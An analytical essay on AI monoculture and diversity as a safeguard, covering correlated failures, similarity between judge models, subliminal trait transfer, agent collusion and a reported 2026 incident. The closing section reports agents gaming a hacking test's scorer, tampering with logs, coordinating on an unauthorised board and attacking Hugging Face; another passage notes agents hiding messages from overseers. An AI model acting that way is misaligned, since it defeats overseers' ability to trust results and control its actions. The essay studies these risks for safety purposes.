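Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm can contain variety. They simulated 1,000 applicants and employers with imperfect estimates of each applicant's value. Employers who all used the average of their separate estimates hired the best people. Employers who each used their own estimate did almost as well, and employers who all used a single estimate did worst. Pooling estimates may be impractical, however, because somebody has to collect all the data and build all the models.

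Employers can also react to what their rivals do. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that hiring improves greatly when firms take into account that rivals may interview the same top-scoring people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it studies, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

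The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm can hinder learning. If all users see the same record and pick whichever of two options has done better so far, they may abandon the better option too early, as the scientists in Zollman's simulations sometimes did. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 successive choices, society identified the better option more often when users were split into groups that didn't share results. A shared algorithm could deliberately try uncertain options, but few people want to buy a car that is probably worse so that later customers can learn from it.

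### Audits of deployed systems

In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much different systems' failures fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people, the expected share is 0.1 per cent. If all three actually fail 2 per cent, the ratio is 20. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while sharing a base model had mixed effects.

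In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined whether commercial AI systems fail on the same inputs. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), they used predictions from nine systems, three each for text, images and speech, from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The data covered 1.7 million items and spanned 2020 to 2022. In each group, all three systems failed or all three succeeded on the same item more often than expected.

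When one system improved, the gains went mainly to people whom other systems already served. Suppose a speech recogniser fails 200 speakers, and its two rivals also fail 50 of them. An update then fixes the problem for 100 of the 200. If the update were equally likely to help each of the 200, about 25 of the 50 speakers with no alternative would benefit. The audit found that people with no alternative benefit less than they would if the gains were spread evenly.

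Hard items, such as mumbled words and blurred pictures, may explain some of the shared failures. Toups and colleagues also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The models failed or succeeded together more often than expected on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such racial difference, so difficult pictures alone probably don't explain the difference in the models' results. But the researchers didn't know who used the commercial systems or for what, so they couldn't measure the harm to people's lives.

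### Several models from one dataset

Training models on separate data would make their failures more independent, but organisations often have only one dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether organisations can still use one dataset to produce models that rarely all fail the same person. Ideally, k models would each have an independent training sample, so if each had a probability q of misjudging a person, the chance that all of them would do so is qᵏ.

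With a single dataset, the answer depends on why the models err. Some errors come from chance during training, and retraining with a new random seed may fix them. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods that are "pointwise replicable". This means that if a developer trains twice with the same seed but on different samples, the two models give the same verdict on any particular person with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, the chance that k models trained on one dataset all misjudge the person is at most:

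(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for all but a share √ρ of possible datasets. If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, then for at least nine datasets in ten the limit is 4 per cent for two models, 0.8 per cent for three and 0.03 per cent for five. Consistency produces variety because, if a seed gives the same verdict on almost any dataset, the verdict depends mostly on the seed, so each new seed is a fresh chance to get it right.

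Retraining can't fix errors that come from gaps in the data. Say one in 1,000 people belongs to an unusual group of reliable borrowers, and the lenders share records of 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every model may reject everyone in it. The chance falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 records and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid the need for more data in such cases.

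The theorems also show that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can have a lower joint failure rate than two copies of one model trained on all of it, if a perfect rule exists and the models can express it. But each model trained on half the data may make more mistakes of its own. The results cover only cases where every model is wrong, and one wrong model can be enough to cause harm. If three lenders each wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad borrowers, and their errors are independent, about 27 per cent of bad borrowers will be approved by at least one.

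### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Even people who work separately may make mistakes on the same cases. In N-version programming, several programmers each write a program from the same specification without contact, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

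The versions were very reliable. On average, each failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Voting among separately developed versions would still have helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three versions picked at random would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenth as many as the average version alone. If failures were independent, the vote would fail on about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30. The six flawless versions also did better than the average vote, but nobody could have identified them from the 200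 tests because all 27 versions had passed.

### When a second system is not a backup

A column in Communications of the ACM questions the popular idea that computer networks would be safer if fewer machines ran Windows. It lists four conditions that must hold before variety makes a system more reliable, and illustrates them with a pair of pumps:

- Redundancy: one pump can do the whole job if the other stops.
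- Independence: the failure of one pump doesn't make the other more likely to fail, and they don't depend on shared resources.
- Deep diversity: the pumps differ so fundamentally that they are unlikely to have the same design faults.
- Interoperability: the pumps work well together.

Variety would be dangerous on the roads. If 30 per cent of drivers switched to the other side, their rule would clash with everyone else's, and drivers can't stand in for one another. The column also mentions a Canadian tax system that failed and stopped people from submitting their returns. A different operating system at the Irish tax office would not have helped them, because Canadians could not have filed their returns there instead.

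The column disputes only the assumption that variety always helps. The same conditions apply to AI. If a company gives half its staff one assistant and half another, the assistants can back each other up only if people can switch when theirs fails. Even without switching, the split limits how many people a single fault affects, which is useful if the company can manage with half its staff working. If the two assistants also pass work to each other, differences in how they interpret instructions can create new errors.

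### AI systems that check one another

AI oversight, the use of AI to evaluate, monitor or train other AI, can provide redundancy because a second model may catch the first one's mistakes. Deep diversity between the models is harder to achieve. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that when models share a blind spot, their agreement looks like confirmation, so the system seems to the people in charge to be working well.

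Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, if each is right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, they would agree 65.3 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If two real models with that accuracy agree 80 per cent of the time, κ is 0.42.

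Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects ability, because better models are both more accurate and more similar to the better judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

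A judge model will approve another model's wrong answer if it would make the same mistake, even if it isn't biased toward a familiar style. Barring models from judging their own work therefore isn't enough to prevent these errors if the judge is a closely related model.

Differences between models also helped when one model trained another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

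Goel and colleagues studied 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this similarity, and using a different architecture might not be enough to prevent it. However, their chance baseline assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options, so tempting wrong options may exaggerate the measured similarity. The models also predate the current generation, and the links between similarity and both judging and training are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problems, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

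### Hidden traits that pass between related models

A model can also pass traits to a related model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In a study reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and the student acquired the trait. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when both models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move the rest of its behaviour towards the teacher's.

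This matters for oversight because developers often train models on other models' output. If a teacher model has a harmful trait, a student trained on its data might acquire it, and so might a monitor trained the same way, even though the data look harmless to anyone who inspects them.

Subliminal learning has been reproduced in open-weight models, but its strength varies between them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump. The trained model named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a control model. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

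Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model.

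Tang and colleagues also show that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They compared students with control models trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
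| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other results suggest that traits pass much less readily between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which traits did pass between model families when the student trained on ordinary text instead of numbers.

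A judge model can pass a trait to a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students trained only on their own answers and a judge's scores still picked up the judge's hidden preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student had different base models. Using a different base model for the judge or monitor is therefore a sensible precaution, though it does not rule out transfer. It also helps to know which models' output the monitor was trained on.

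### What variety costs

Alternatives are often weaker than the best system, and how much this matters depends on how the operator uses them. Suppose one monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions and another catches 80 per cent, including three fifths of those the first misses. If both check every action, together they catch 98 per cent. If each checks half of the actions, they catch 87.5 per cent on average, which is worse than using the first alone. However, checking everything twice costs more and usually produces more false alarms.

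Each additional system also has to be secured. If each of five suppliers has a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in is nearly 10 per cent. That risk is acceptable if the other four can carry on without the fifth, but not if every supplier holds the same confidential records.

Using several systems also leaves fewer tests for each one. Suppose an operator can run 10,000 tests, and a system has a fault that appears on one input in 5,000. Running all the tests on that system gives an 86 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the operator divides the tests equally among five systems, the chance of finding such a fault in any one of them falls to 33 per cent. The operator can reuse some tests across all five, but must still run them on each system and repeat them after each update.

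## Many AI systems with different goals as a safeguard

Two monitors can back each other up because both are meant to catch dangerous actions. Some researchers want AI systems to differ in their goals as well, so that they compete and keep one another from doing harm.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that perfect alignment, meaning AI that always acts in line with human values, is mathematically impossible. They therefore suggest accepting some misalignment and managing it through a mix of competing systems, which they call agentic neurodivergence. The idea is that if one system starts to cause harm, others can counterbalance it (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026).

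*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2025 preprint by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, defined agentic neurodivergence as competing AIs with "orthogonal or partially overlapping goals", where orthogonal means unrelated. The published version defines it as deliberately giving agents different objectives, each based on a principle. One agent might aim for the best overall outcome, another might follow moral rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. This leaves less room for agents with arbitrary goals, though the published experiment still includes some.

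### What the impossibility proof shows

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no method can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues apply this result to AI.

1. Take any program and any input.
2. Build an AI agent that runs the program on that input in the background.
3. Design the agent so that its answers become constant if the program stops, and keep changing if it doesn't.
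4. A method that could tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle could then also tell whether any program will stop.
5. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such method exists.

This proves that no single method works for every possible agent. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend the conclusion to any agent based on a language model, which doesn't follow. The proof uses an agent designed to be hard to check, but some agents are easy to check. For example, anyone can read the code of an agent that answers "no" to everything and verify that it has settled.

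Developers can also limit how long a system runs. In the group's experiment, comments were limited to 512 tokens and debates to 45 minutes. Such a system may still be unpredictable in practice, because checking every conversation it could have would take far too long, but Turing's theorem does not concern this kind of time limit.

Settling is also different from alignment. An agent that always recommends the same harmful plan has settled without being aligned, while a good doctor keeps changing her advice as new evidence comes in. A system may also be safe even if nobody can prove it. The proof therefore doesn't establish that misalignment is inevitable.

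A second argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that a general AI must sometimes rely on rules of thumb, which makes it unpredictable, and that any system built to control it has the same weakness. But a control can be much simpler than the thing it controls. A payment system that refuses every transfer above £100 enforces that limit however unpredictable the AI using it is. Nobody knows, though, how to write a rule like "don't manipulate anyone" that simply.

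De Melo and colleagues (2025) consider the same problem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no method can check every possible AI, but argue that developers could build systems from operations already proved to be aligned. They also propose requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This answers the claim that undecidability always rules out proof, but somebody would still have to define alignment precisely and prove that the operations meet that definition, which is far beyond what anyone has done for a large language model.

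The impossibility argument also counts against the proposed remedy. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason that predicting it is, yet their proposal depends on agents steering one another. If the argument holds, nobody can determine whether one agent will settle, let alone whether a group of agents will all settle on something harmful.

The argument for using many AI systems with different goals as a safeguard would be better if it relied on a weaker premise, that developers can't currently guarantee that a capable AI system is aligned. This is reason enough to want protection in case it isn't.

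### When every system must fail and when one is enough

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that if the agents' goals are orthogonal, the chance of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. They made this claim in the main text of the preprint but moved it to the supplementary information of the published paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*.

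If n agents each turn harmful with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Independent agents | All harmful | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Ten copies of one system that always turn harmful together would have a 10 per cent chance of harm in both columns. Which column matters depends on whether the harm takes all ten agents or only one. Independent agents are safer than copies if all ten must approve a payment before any money moves, but more dangerous if any one of them can publish the recipe for a poison. If at least six of the ten must agree, as in a majority vote, the chance of harm from independent agents is about 0.015 per cent.

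The chance that all the agents are harmful falls exponentially only if they turn harmful independently, and different goals don't guarantee that. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that turns all ten agents harmful at once, such as a weakness to the same malicious message, and that each agent can also turn harmful independently, which brings its total risk to 10 per cent. The chance that all ten are harmful is then about 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher than if their risks were fully independent. Adding more agents with the same flaw can't bring it below 1 per cent. Such flaws are plausible, since even models from different companies share many errors.

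Agents with different goals may also have the same reasons to do harm. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) review arguments that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Even an agent that only calculates digits of π would benefit from more computers. Agents that want the same resources may well compete for them, but this needn't help anyone else, just as competition between two logging companies doesn't protect the forest.

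The proposal is more promising if agents can stop one another. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, each well-behaved agent has a 50 per cent chance of stopping any harmful one, and all these chances are independent. Each of the other nine agents then has a 45 per cent chance of being well-behaved and stopping a given harmful agent, so the harmful agent gets past all nine only 0.46 per cent of the time (0.55⁹). On average, one of the ten agents is harmful, so the chance that any harmful agent succeeds is also below half a per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single unchecked agent.

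But suppose that in one case out of five, the harm takes a form that none of the agents can recognise. In those cases a single harmful agent is enough to cause harm, and there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is harmful, so the overall chance of harm rises to about 13 per cent. Ten agents that check each other would then be more dangerous than one unchecked agent.

### Ten debates about ethics

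To test their proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions, including whether to allow euthanasia for any kind of suffering and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". They prompted agents to take roles, such as putting humans first, balancing the environment with the economy, or maximising efficiency. Some agents, called red agents, had the job of changing the others' minds.

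The researchers compared two groups:

- Proprietary models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The red agent was a human expert in AI ethics who questioned, for example, whether human life has intrinsic value. (This group also included Meta's LLaMA, although Meta lets people download its weights.)
- Open models, two of which were red agents. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting humans first, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions, such as having AI govern in order to enforce ecological balance.

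The agents took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments at most. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in total. They measured how steady an agent's opinion was with an opinion stability index:

OSI = 0.4M + 0.3(1 − C) + 0.3(1 − T)

M is how similar the comment is in meaning to the recent conversation. C is how much the complexity of the text has changed since the previous comment, as a share of the full range, and T is how much its emotional tone has changed. An opinion change counts when the index drops below a threshold. Two further scores are used to attribute the change to a red agent if its comments were close enough in time and meaning, or if shifts in its comments accompanied the change.

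The proprietary models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, while the open models' comments formed more than 12. The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, while the open ones often did, and the red agents influenced most of the other open models. The general tone stayed positive in both groups. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more stable but less adaptable, and that the open models' diversity makes the group more resilient.

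The two versions of the study differ on how much the human red agent influenced the models. The preprint's conclusion describes proprietary models as more sensitive to human attempts to change their opinions, but the published article reports that the human rarely caused major shifts.

The comparison between the groups is also uneven. At least 11 open models appear by name in the results but only five proprietary ones, and more speakers tend to produce more clusters. The open group had two red agents, both programs, while the proprietary group had one, a person. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that the second red agent probably accounts for some of the extra variety.

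The opinion stability index can register a change of opinion when an agent repeats its position in a much gloomier tone. If M is 0.8, complexity stays the same and tone changes by 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the index is 0.62, which is below the threshold when that is set as high as 0.7. An agent that keeps its view while the others change theirs may also score lower than one that changes with them, because M compares each comment with the recent conversation.

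The threshold is the median score for the topic minus half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If scores spread symmetrically around the median, this is the 25th percentile, so a quarter of the comments will fall below it no matter how little anyone's opinion changes, unless most scores are so high that the threshold reaches its upper limit of 0.7.

The method also attributes changes of opinion to red agents too easily. In a debate of 50 comments, if an opinion changes right after a red agent's comment, a similarity in meaning of just over 0.4 is enough for the method to attribute the change to that agent. Comments on the same question can easily be that similar. The researchers checked a selection of debates themselves, but they don't report using independent judges.

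### From opinions to real conflict

Even with better measurements, these debates would not show that a mixture of agents is safer. The red agents pushed the others towards extreme positions, and the open models gave way more often. If a harmful agent can persuade the others, they are poor safeguards against it, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues count this result as resilience because the group kept a wide range of opinions. Such influence also undermines the exponential formula, which assumes that one agent turning harmful doesn't make another more likely to.

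King's College London describes commercial models as harder to correct if they are already off course. This is a reasonable guess, since a model that resists bad arguments might resist good ones too. However, the experiment didn't start with a harmful model and try to correct it. A stubborn model that starts out well behaved might also help a group resist a harmful agent.

The published article describes a simulated environment with resources, shared tasks and room for conflict, but it reports results only from the debates. Agents in a debate can argue for or against rule by AI, but they cannot bring it about or prevent it. Their roles also came from prompts, and a model told to play an extremist may produce extreme arguments without pursuing extreme goals in its other work. A capable system that really had harmful goals might instead hide them.

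A better test would let the agents act, for instance by moving money, reading one another's records and blocking suspicious actions in a simulated company. Some runs would begin with one harmful agent. Researchers would compare mixed groups with groups of copies of the best single model, using the same number of agents and the same amount of computation, and count how many harmful actions succeeded. They would also count the harmless actions that the agents blocked, because a group that blocked everything would prevent harm but get no work done.

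### The case for a balance among AI systems

There are good reasons to want several AI systems that can check each other, even if the impossibility argument fails. If one system controls everything, nothing outside it can limit the damage when it goes wrong. Governments divide power between courts, parliaments and ministers for much the same reason.

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can use very capable AI systems to check one another, because a conspiracy among them would be fragile if they had different knowledge and goals and no shared history. If a plot needs ten agents to keep quiet, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will report it. This helps only if agents have a way to report and people act on the reports in time.

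Society may end up with many agents whether or not it plans to. Pierucci and colleagues describe distributional AGI safety, a Google DeepMind agenda by Tomašev and colleagues. It is about a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, arises from many specialised agents working together instead of from one system. The remaining question would then be how to govern the population of agents.

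The comparison with nature is less helpful. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues point out that diversity makes ecosystems resilient. But an ecosystem can recover from a disaster even if some of its species die out, and people care in particular about whether humans survive.

### Collusion, races and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goals get in each other's way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and it may do damage. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people don't want them to. Giving agents different goals may make collusion harder, but it also makes conflict possible.

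Agents with different goals can also collude. Suppose two agents sell the same product for rival companies. It costs £4 to make, and 100 customers will each pay up to £10 for one. If competition drives the price down to £5 and the sellers share the customers equally, each makes £50. If both charge £10, each makes £300, so both gain from high prices even though they compete for customers. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents in simulated markets divided up products or reduced competition without instructions to do so. Each agent was doing its assigned job, so testing it alone might not have revealed a problem. Agents can also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text or prices.

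Competition can also lead to cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that race to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger. Competing AI agents could also cut corners if those that stop to check their work lose business to those that don't.

Responsibility may also be unclear when many agents contribute to a harmful result. Suppose one agent collects personal data for a legitimate survey, another writes a program to search it, and a third uses the program to choose targets for fraud. The first two agents may have done nothing their owners would recognise as wrong. Pierucci and colleagues note that Tomašev and colleagues worry about such gaps in accountability.

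Pierucci and colleagues propose managing these risks with rules and institutions. Their "governance graph" sets out who can act, what others can observe, what consequences each action has for the agent, and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make good behaviour each agent's best option. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues prefer to avoid central control, because a controlling system would be another agent that nobody can fully control. But the balance of power in a government depends on more than rivalry. A court can stop a minister because the law gives it the power to do so and other people obey its rulings. Competing agents would need similar powers over one another, and someone would have to decide which powers each agent has.

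### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A large number of agents can coordinate instead of checking one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

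The agents ran in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, a hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's figures as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

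This incident did not test a diverse population, because all the agents were OpenAI's and had a common interest in finding out how the scoring program worked. Agents from several companies, with deliberately opposed goals, might have been less willing to cooperate or more likely to report the others. But the attack went ahead even though about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, which shows that agents have to do more than refrain from joining in to act as a safeguard.
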